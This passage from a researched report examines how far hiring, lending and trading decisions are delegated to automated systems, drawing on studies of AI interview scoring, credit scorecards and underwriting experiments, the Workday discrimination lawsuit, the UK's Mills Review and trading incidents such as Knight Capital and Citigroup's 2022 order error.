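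Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. After the study ended, he took an unpaid post as the firm's Chief AI Economist, with a five-year research partnership. The paper discloses this, and the firm had no say in the analysis, but a replication at another company would be useful.

### When an AI scores the answers

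Avery and colleagues tested the step that the Philippine firm left to people. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and 3,296 people applied. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to interview questions alone, by audio or video. A group of 94 got a live online interview, and 667 had no interview to complete. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then separately scored the same 1,019 interviews.

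More than half of the applicants facing a recorded interview dropped out before anyone scored them. About 40% continued to the next step, compared with about 68% of those facing a live interview and about 85% of those with no interview. Highly qualified applicants dropped out too, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. An employer would record these people as withdrawals, so a check of the applicants the system had rejected would miss them.

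In a separate survey experiment, people interested in such jobs thought a recorded interview meant more competitors and a less fair process. These reactions may be consistent with the Philippine results, because the voice agent there replied and asked follow-up questions, whereas a recording platform gives applicants no person or AI to talk to.

Among those who did finish, the AI tool's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting employment and seniority 12 months later. Recruiters scored differently at different times of day, let the first answer influence their marks for the rest, and gave strong and weak candidates similar ratings. These problems were smaller or absent in the AI tool's scores. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial groups, mainly African Americans and Hispanic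 Americans, was over 7 points higher.

This is the best evidence here for letting software judge an interview, but having a job a year later is a flawed measure of success because it depends on other employers' decisions. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same assessment tool, and if some of the applicants' later employers used it too, its scores would predict success partly because they helped determine who was hired. Seniority on a LinkedIn profile also doesn't establish that someone did the job well.

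### Recruiters with and without a list

A Danish study compared software, people and the two together in shortlisting, and looked at gender balance. Kaya and Bogers used records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, with names, photos, birth dates and genders hidden. Since 2023, a model has recommended candidates before recruiters start searching. Recruiters can go through the recommendations and then search for more candidates, or skip them and rely only on their own search.

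The fairness measure compares men and women with suitable qualifications:

$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman, qualified})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man, qualified})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If a list included 12 of every 100 qualified women and 20 of every 100 qualified men, the ratio would be 0.6. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for the minimum acceptable ratio.

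Across 58,765 vacancies, the model's lists were less fair than those of recruiters who searched without it. The fairest lists came from recruiters who reviewed its recommendations and then searched for more candidates. For each vacancy, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people on average, so they did far more than approve a list.

Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that an active search by a recruiter can offset some of the imbalance in a recommended list. When reviewers only pick from the list, its bias can carry over directly into their choices.

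In the American experiment, by contrast, AI shortlists included more women than human shortlists did. The tools and jobs were different, and so was the information the human assessors had. The Danish recruiters worked from CVs that hid applicants' gender, while people assessing an audio or video interview can usually guess it. Whether software makes hiring fairer depends partly on the human process it replaces.

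### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants outside an experiment seldom learn which stage rejected them, which is the central difficulty in Derek Mobley's case against Workday. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, lost an IT job around 2017. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he recalls that rejections arrived within minutes and that one, at 1:30 on a weekend morning, convinced him no human was involved. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

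An email at that hour suggests that nobody had just finished reading his application, but it doesn't show which software was responsible. A knockout question can reject someone instantly without any AI, and a recruiter's decision from Friday afternoon can go out in an overnight batch. ITPro reports that another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says she was told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement she actually met. A badly written filter or a parsing error could produce that message as easily as a biased ranking.

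In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case against Workday continue on a claim of disparate impact, that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group regardless of intent. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly be acting as an agent of the employers who used its software. This matters because employers are normally responsible for their own hiring, and Workday argues that its customers control theirs.

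Her ruling of 22 June 2026 let most of the amended claims proceed. Workday had argued that California's employment law could not cover people who lived and applied elsewhere. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge disagreed at this stage because the plaintiffs allege that the scores and rejections come from Workday's operations in California. She also kept a claim that the software penalises gaps in employment, which could disadvantage people who have been ill. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons. The ruling decided only whether the allegations would break the law if true, not whether they are true.

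The dispute has since moved to whether applicants can sue as a group. The judge had provisionally allowed a collective age claim in May 2025, and an order of 7 October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined it, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify much larger classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether it discriminates.

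Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

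It also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected or ignored everywhere. Their experiences would look alike whether or not the features made things worse. A useful test would compare similar applicants, both hired and rejected, with the features on and off.

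Nobody has yet made that comparison in public. The plaintiffs have not proved that the disputed features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit, that a low score led to rejection, or that the scores were worse for older, Black or disabled applicants. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data handed over in the case contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

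Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, as Workday has asked, its members could still sue individually. But each would first have to find out whether the employer had turned on a disputed feature.

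## Lending: from application to credit decision

Lenders get better feedback on their decisions than employers do. A borrower either repays or doesn't, and within a few years a lender has thousands of outcomes to compare with what it knew when each borrower applied. Using those records, lenders openly replaced much of their staff's judgement with formulas decades before the current interest in AI.

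### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, a lender takes its past loans and estimates how each fact it knew about a borrower relates to default, the failure to repay as agreed. The usual method is logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability of default, the odds of default are $p/(1-p)$, and the model predicts the natural logarithm of those odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n.$$

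Each $x$ is a fact about the borrower, such as whether she missed a payment in the past two years, and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from the past loans. Log-odds are convenient because the lender can add up the contributions of different facts and still get a probability between 0 and 1.

The lender then rescales the log-odds into points, so that safer borrowers score higher. Suppose it uses

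$$\text{score} = 500 - \frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A borrower who scores 500 on this scale is as likely to default as to repay, and every extra 20 points halves the odds of default. At 580 points the odds are 16 to 1 that she will repay, and at 600 they are 32 to 1.

Each weight becomes a fixed number of points, which a clerk could add up by hand. An applicant might earn the following points on an invented scorecard.

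| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 520 | 520 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 10 | 20 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 15 | 40 |
| Share of card limit in use | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 25% | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 570 | 630 |

Her score of 570 means the odds that she will repay are about 11 to 1, or an 8.1% chance of default. The missed payment alone lowered her score by 25 points.

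Whether an 8.1% chance of default is acceptable depends on what the lender stands to gain or lose, which the scorecard does not cover. If the lender earns $400 when a borrower repays and loses $6,400 when one defaults, it breaks even at repayment odds of 16 to 1, so it sets its cut-off at 580, the score that corresponds to those odds. It would expect to lose about $150 by lending to this applicant.

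### Narrowing the manual-review band

The lender sends everyone who scores from 560 to 599 to an underwriter because these scores are close to the cut-off. The underwriter phones the applicant and learns that her bank caused the missed payment by mistake. Without the missed payment, she would score 595, with a 3.6% chance of default and an expected profit of about $156. The underwriter approves the loan.

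Now suppose the lender narrows the band. For every 1,000 applicants, the results might be:

| Manual-review band | Automatic refusals | Underwriter's decisions | Automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 to 599 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 575 to 584 | 410 | 80 | 510 |
| None, cut-off at 580 | 450 | 0 | 550 |

With the narrower band, underwriters decide 80 cases instead of 300, and an applicant with 570 points gets an automatic refusal. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal, so she might learn about the missed payment and dispute it, but nobody at the lender will have checked it before refusing her. The scorecard hasn't changed, so a test of its accuracy would give the same result as before.

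Lenders have a financial reason not to review applications that fall just below the cut-off. dotData's *Automated Loan Decisioning* puts the typical cost of underwriting a car loan at $40 to $70 per application, with most underwriters handling 80 to 120 applications a month. dotData sells automation software, so it has an interest in making manual review look expensive, but the figures are plausible for a skilled employee. If one in five of these reviews uncovered a mistake worth $156, the average gain would be about $31 per review, less than the review cost. The lender would save money by skipping the reviews, even though it would refuse some people it should have approved.

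Manual review doesn't always help the applicant either. According to dotData, it often ends in rejection, or in the applicant giving up.

### Why lenders gave up discretion

Before credit scoring, a loan officer often judged an applicant's character in person, and two officers at the same bank could treat the same borrower differently. American lenders began using scorecards in the late 1950s to reduce losses and make decisions more consistent across branches.

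The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act let lenders consider an applicant's age more freely in a statistically sound scoring system than in a loan officer's judgement, provided that older applicants did not lose points for their age.

Mortgages followed in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems. Freddie Mac promoted its system as making lending simpler and fairer. A study of Boston by Munnell and colleagues had found that in the early 1990s lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than similar White applicants.

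*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that adopting credit scoring also raised a large car finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and the rest from offering more generous loans to safer ones.

Of the four areas in this report, lending is the clearest case of people choosing to delegate decisions to automated systems and defending that choice in public. They said they wanted to limit loan officers' discretion.

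### A car lender that used both

One of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. Each application had an even chance of going to the system or to a person. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the outcomes of about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships. The applications led to about 140,000 loans.

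The system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more than the 26.4% earned on loans underwritten by people, making them 10.2% more profitable. The default rate on the system's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. The system also charged 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest, so a borrower who would have repaid either way was better off with a human underwriter.

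The published *Rise of the Machines* reports an experiment in which people and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, where it might seem most useful to keep people, human performance fell sharply while the system's stayed fairly stable.

The underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. The lender had a limit on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the car's value. Above 125%, high-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Lenders competed for these loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win had reason to favour risky borrowers just below the limit, where she could still offer a competitive rate. Human-underwritten loans just below 125% went to riskier borrowers, at lower rates. After three years, the system's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower, and its profit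 advantage there was 27.9%.

The lender might have recovered some of that money by supervising its underwriters differently, so not all of the system's advantage came from better prediction. The experiment also compared whole processes. Applications were randomly assigned to the system or an underwriter, but approvals, prices and dealers' choices then determined which ones became loans. Many of the loans were still running, so part of the profit had to be estimated. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose outcomes were fully known, the system's advantage was 2.5 points, close to the overall result.

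Some car lenders automate a large share of their applications, while others still rely mainly on people, as Khoei points out in *When Models Fail*.

### Letting lenders adjust a credit line

A different experiment kept people in charge and made it easier for them to depart from the model. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for trade creditors (suppliers that deliver goods before collecting payment). Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends how much credit to allow.

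The economists studied 428 of these suppliers, which together had close to 500,000 customers. A randomly chosen half got a "slider" for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, with instructions to use their expertise and private information. In this group, the gap between the credit suppliers gave and the credit the model recommended grew 18% more than in the control group. Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, typically making many small cuts and a few large increases.

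Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The improvement came mostly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. The car parts merchants had a similar advantage with new products.

Suppliers with the slider did worse on payment where several of them competed for the same customer. They may have accepted that risk deliberately, since their orders grew 68% more than the control group's. The model predicted late payment, but suppliers also want sales. However, the order figures came mainly from contact with the borrowers and from their projections, so they are less reliable than the payment records.

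Suppliers in the control group could also depart from the recommendation, and many did, so the experiment did not compare people with a machine. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, the team had not registered its choice of subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the overall improvement to the slider. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, also reports this improvement.

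Differences in what the people knew and wanted may help reconcile the two experiments. A supplier deals with the same customer month after month and bears the loss if that customer doesn't pay. The car underwriters assessed applications that came through dealers and had an incentive to win the deal. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern consistent with this explanation at a company lending to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into a form), and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

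How a lender asks its staff to use the model may also affect their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

### Race and mortgage decisions

American mortgage lenders usually have an automated system make a recommendation and an underwriter make the final decision. Fannie Mae's system, the most widely used, considers factors such as credit history, debts, savings and the size of the deposit. It is not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for race such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors but not the formula.

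*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares automated systems' recommendations with lenders' decisions, using confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The systems withheld a favourable recommendation from 6% of applicants, lenders refused 10%, and the two disagreed in 9% of cases. These figures imply that lenders refused roughly 6.5% of all applicants despite a favourable recommendation and approved about 2.5% without one, so most disagreements went against the applicant.

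Many of these departures probably involved little discretion. Lenders often add stricter rules of their own, such as a higher minimum credit score, and an underwriter who applies one is following a different formula. Other underwriters reject applications because they can't verify the applicant's income or because the house is worth less than expected.

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White ones. Following every recommendation from the systems, which could not take race into account, would have lowered these rates to 14% and 5%, leaving a gap of about 9 percentage points. Much of the gap reflects differences in credit scores, debts and deposits. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may stem partly from discrimination elsewhere, for instance in employment.

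Among similar applicants at the same lender, the gap shrank to 2 points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and about 1 for Hispanic applicants. The gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants were far smaller than those in the Boston study.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining gap overstates discrimination, because lenders see information missing from the records, such as cash reserves. Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get a favourable recommendation from the automated system than White applicants who looked identical in the records. The system had no data on race, so it must have been responding to some other difference. But the same test found almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so the missing information does much less to explain why lenders refused them more often.

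It is also unclear whether removing personal contact closes the gap. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that from 2009 to 2015, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But in the later mortgage records, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at financial technology lenders than at other lenders.

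An accurate and fair decision rule also can't prevent poor service from the people who handle the application. Black borrowers who got a mortgage were far more likely than White ones to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork, even after Bhutta and colleagues allowed for differences in their loans and finances.

### Long relationships in a crisis

A bank that has lent to a company for ten years knows things the accounts don't show. Economists call the use of such knowledge relationship lending. This knowledge can help the company in a crisis, when the bank knows the business is sound despite a bad quarter. In normal times the bank can exploit this advantage, because a rival that knows less about the company may not offer a better deal.

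*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) studies how AI scoring affected both sides of this bargain in Italy. It uses quarterly data on 124 banks and 170,645 companies for 2019 and 2020, before and after Covid arrived. Every company borrowed from at least two banks, so the paper could compare how different banks treated the same company at the same time.

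At banks without AI scoring, companies with longer relationships with their bank got less new credit and paid more for it in 2019, but did better in 2020. In *How artificial intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi estimate that the effect of doubling a relationship's length rose by 1.36 percentage points for loan growth and fell by 0.09 points for interest rates between the two years.

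At banks with AI scoring, neither effect changed significantly. Their long-standing customers got better terms than those of other banks in 2019 and about the same terms in 2020. Combining AI scoring with long relationships therefore benefited these companies in normal times, but AI gave them no extra protection during the shock.

The AI banks responded more to a company's own results. When annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation were €0.8 million higher, quarterly loan growth was 1.0% higher at AI banks and 0.4% higher at other banks. Interest rates were 0.35 percentage points lower at AI banks and 0.13 percentage points lower at the others. This is probably better risk assessment in the usual case, but a lockdown can wipe out a sound company's earnings, and a banker who has known the company for years may be more willing to wait for them to recover.

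Only 9 of the 126 banks used AI for credit scoring at the start, and 14 of the other 117 were using it by the end. Larger banks were more likely to adopt it. The survey used to classify the banks recorded whether each had invested in AI scoring, but not how much weight staff gave the scores, so these results are weaker evidence about human judgement than either randomised experiment.

### Small loans and large ones

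In some consumer lending, human decisions have nearly disappeared. Upstart, an American company, provides models that assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It reported in November that over 90% of the 574,089 loans it arranged in the third quarter were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart" (Upstart, 2026). The share was already 91% a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

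The percentage covers only loans, so it doesn't show how many applicants Upstart's models rejected or whether anyone read their applications. The phrase "by Upstart" also doesn't rule out involvement by a partner bank's staff.

These loans averaged about $7,100. At dotData's figure of $40 to $70 per loan, underwriting them all manually would have cost $23 million to $40 million. Upstart's operating income that quarter was $36 million. The company is now also automating more of its car and home lending. finanzen.at's *Upstart* (2026) attributes the improved margins on those loans to automated underwriting and lower spending on manual review.

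A lender can afford more human analysis when a company wants to borrow $5 million, since $5,000 of an analyst's time is only 0.1% of the loan. The lender also has fewer comparable defaults to learn from, and more of the relevant information is in contracts, forecasts and conversations with the company's managers. Commercial lenders use risk models, but they commonly let a bank manager adjust the score based on this information. They tend to adopt AI gradually, by having it prepare parts of the credit file.

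The Bank of England's 2024 survey, which found that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous, is still the best overall guide to Britain. It covered 118 financial firms and counted uses of AI rather than loans, so it doesn't show how many British loans are approved automatically. Most of the uses had little impact on the business or its customers, according to The Stack. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* adds that nearly half the firms using AI only partially understood it, and that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the two regulators are working on an update.

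### AI agents and the Mills Review

A scorecard automates the choice between approval and refusal, but an AI agent could also collect the documents, ask about inconsistencies, set the terms and release the money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms and consumers to delegate more of these tasks to AI. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes AI that will start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits.

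CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The figures cover agents in general, so they don't show how many lenders let an agent approve loans or plan to.

According to the law firm CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review found the existing rules broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. It also concluded that when many firms depend on the same AI, the regulator can't supervise them only one by one. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, advise firms to map where their systems act autonomously. To do this properly, a lender would have to record the width of its manual-review bands as well as the models it uses.

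A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the regulator to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The regulator also plans to review, within three to six months of the report, which activities its rules cover. It is keeping the Senior Managers Regime, so named bank executives will remain accountable for lending even when no employee assessed the individual borrower.

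## Trading: from order to execution

A firm selling shares usually can't wait a day for a second opinion, as a lender can with a loan application, because the price may change within a second. Trading firms therefore gave up case-by-case approval earlier and more completely than lenders or employers did, at least for one part of the work.

Trading has two parts. Strategy is the choice of what to hold, and execution is turning a decision to buy or sell into actual trades. A pension fund manager may spend weeks deciding to sell $50 million of a company's shares, and software then carries out the sale in hundreds of smaller trades without further input from her.

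Automation in trading began with execution. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began sending small orders electronically to its trading floor, where a person still completed the trade. Computers later took over matching buyers and sellers. Some firms have also automated strategy. An index fund holds whatever its index contains, and a high-frequency trading firm, which buys and sells within fractions of a second, lets software choose its positions. But according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was still little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment activities.

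Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch write in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (2025) that algorithmic trading "now dominates financial markets". Its share depends on the market and on what one counts, and the best-known official estimates are old. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, noted that estimates for high-frequency trading alone were typically half of share volume or more. For a sample of European shares in 2013, the European Securities and Markets Authority put high-frequency trading at 24% of the value traded when it counted only specialist firms, and at 43% when it classified traders by how briefly their orders lasted. In a 2020 report on currency markets, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) put execution algorithms at 10% to 20% of spot trading (trades for immediate delivery). None of these figures covers every kind of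 algorithm, so the total share in each market was probably higher.

### The path of an order

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares. A trader types the order into an order management system and picks an algorithm to carry it out. Before the order goes any further, the system checks it against limits, such as a maximum value.

An order over a limit triggers either a soft block or a hard block. The trader can override a soft block, which is a warning, but not a hard block, which stops the order.

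If the order passes, the algorithm slices this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, because offering all 100,000 shares at once would push the price down. A common method aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), an average in which larger trades count for more. The algorithm spreads the sale in line with the market's usual activity:

$$q_t = Q\,\frac{v_t}{V},$$

where $Q$ is the number of shares to sell, $v_t$ is the volume that usually trades in period $t$, and $V$ is the usual volume for the whole day. If 12% of a normal day's trading happens in the first half hour, the algorithm sells 12,000 shares then.

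Another program, called a router, sends each child order to an exchange. The exchange applies its own limits, and its computers match the order with a buyer. Meanwhile, staff at the selling firm watch for alerts, and the trader can cancel whatever remains unsold.

People decide to sell, choose the algorithm and its settings, respond to the warnings and watch the results. Nobody looks at most of the child orders before execution.

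### Why nobody approves each trade

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that when firms raced to reach the same price on the London Stock Exchange, the race most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is enough time for at least 25,000 races of that length to finish one after another.

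Even slower strategies produce too many orders for a trader to approve individually. Selling a basket of 300 different stocks, with each order split into 100 pieces, produces 30,000 child orders. At five seconds each, a trader would need about 42 hours to approve one day's sale.

Firms have moved the human decision earlier. Instead of approving each order, someone sets the largest order the system may send, or how far a price may move before trading stops. That person is then "on the loop", watching the system trade. This can work well, but whoever sets a limit has to guess which orders will turn out to be mistakes.

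### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, traced the episode to a nervous market and one very large sale. A fund company wanted protection against falling prices, so it set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

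The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. A rule like this can speed up selling at the worst moment. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If frightened traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived. Something similar happened that afternoon, when high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

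The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds during the 2010 sale, when the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the planned total. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, even though the algorithm kept selling. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it gave buyers' orders time to arrive.

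Pauses had the opposite effect in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp move so that staff could assess the market. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, few buyers were left. Some shares sold for a cent each, matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be filled. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

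The 2010 report did not identify Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had used software that day to place large futures orders without intending to trade on them. American prosecutors later charged him, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's sale and Sarao's orders each contributed.

### Knight Capital in 2012

The fund company's algorithm followed its user's instructions, but staff at Knight Capital, a large American broker, did not know what their software was doing.

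On 1 August 2012 Knight began using new code to route customers' orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had forgotten to copy the code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so it didn't stop.

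In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders, so a person would have had to notice the breach and act.

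When Knight's staff did act, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too. The staff had formal authority to stop everything, but they had little effective control because they did not know which part was broken.

### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had far more safeguards than Knight, and its error began with a person. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning of the error almost minute by minute, as does the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks.

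A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to offset a position the bank was taking on for a client. A tool normally available for building the basket was down, so the trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, which brought the basket to $444 billion.

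The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at relied on an outside price feed that was also down. The field used a price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The bank had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, that warning gave only a message that the total could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list.

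The hard blocks still stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last pop-up to confirm the rest. This one was short and displayed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, or some 3,400 times the intended sale.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
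| Trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators report the hard blocks differently. The PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711, while the FCA says hard blocks stopped 58 orders. The FCA describes two types of hard block, a limit of $2 billion and a limit of 200 million shares, both for a single company's shares. Some orders probably broke both limits and produced two alerts each. The FCA's press release gives the blocked total as $255 billion because it also includes the seven orders that the trading system refused.

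The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had intended but only 0.3% of the basket. The hard blocks helped limit the sale, as did the VWAP algorithm, which was spreading the orders over the rest of the day and so left time for someone to notice. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it almost £62 million.

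The people responsible for monitoring did not catch the error. The usual team was on planned leave, and another desk was covering. In six seconds, that desk's screen received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The screen also showed that a single trader was the source, so the desk did not need to read every alert, which at five seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes, longer than the sale lasted. During the sale, the desk called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale and followed it up four hours later.

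The trader found the mistake by chance. At 09:07 they opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking, expecting the bank to hold about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. Instead, the screen showed a shortfall of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts.

A trader who was asked twice to confirm a sale clicked through both times, but recognised the error within minutes when a number differed from what they expected. A confirmation box appears when the trader already believes the order is right. Hard blocks worked here because they don't depend on what the trader believes.

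These controls depended on how people had set them, though, and more than 40% of the basket got past them because the $2 billion limit was so high and applied to each company's shares separately. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, but nobody had introduced it in London. The London system also had a hard block on orders that were large relative to a share's normal daily volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithm. According to the FCA, either block would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied to the order. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the Covid turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

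The bank has since added a hard block on London baskets above $4 billion. This would stop a repeat of the error, but that limit is 69 times the size of the sale the trader intended. A $3 billion mistake could get past it, leaving the bank to rely on its other limits or on somebody reading a warning.

Human intervention after a hard stop can also go wrong. According to the PRA, in May 2018 the same bank had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares back to the exchange with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system didn't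 link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one at a time.

### When the New York floor closed

Markets would not necessarily be better off without human traders. On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of Covid and continued trading electronically. The exchange already ran largely on algorithms, so the closure gave economists a rare chance to compare trading by algorithms and people together with trading by algorithms alone.

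Brogaard and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected shares with the change in similar shares that the closure did not affect:

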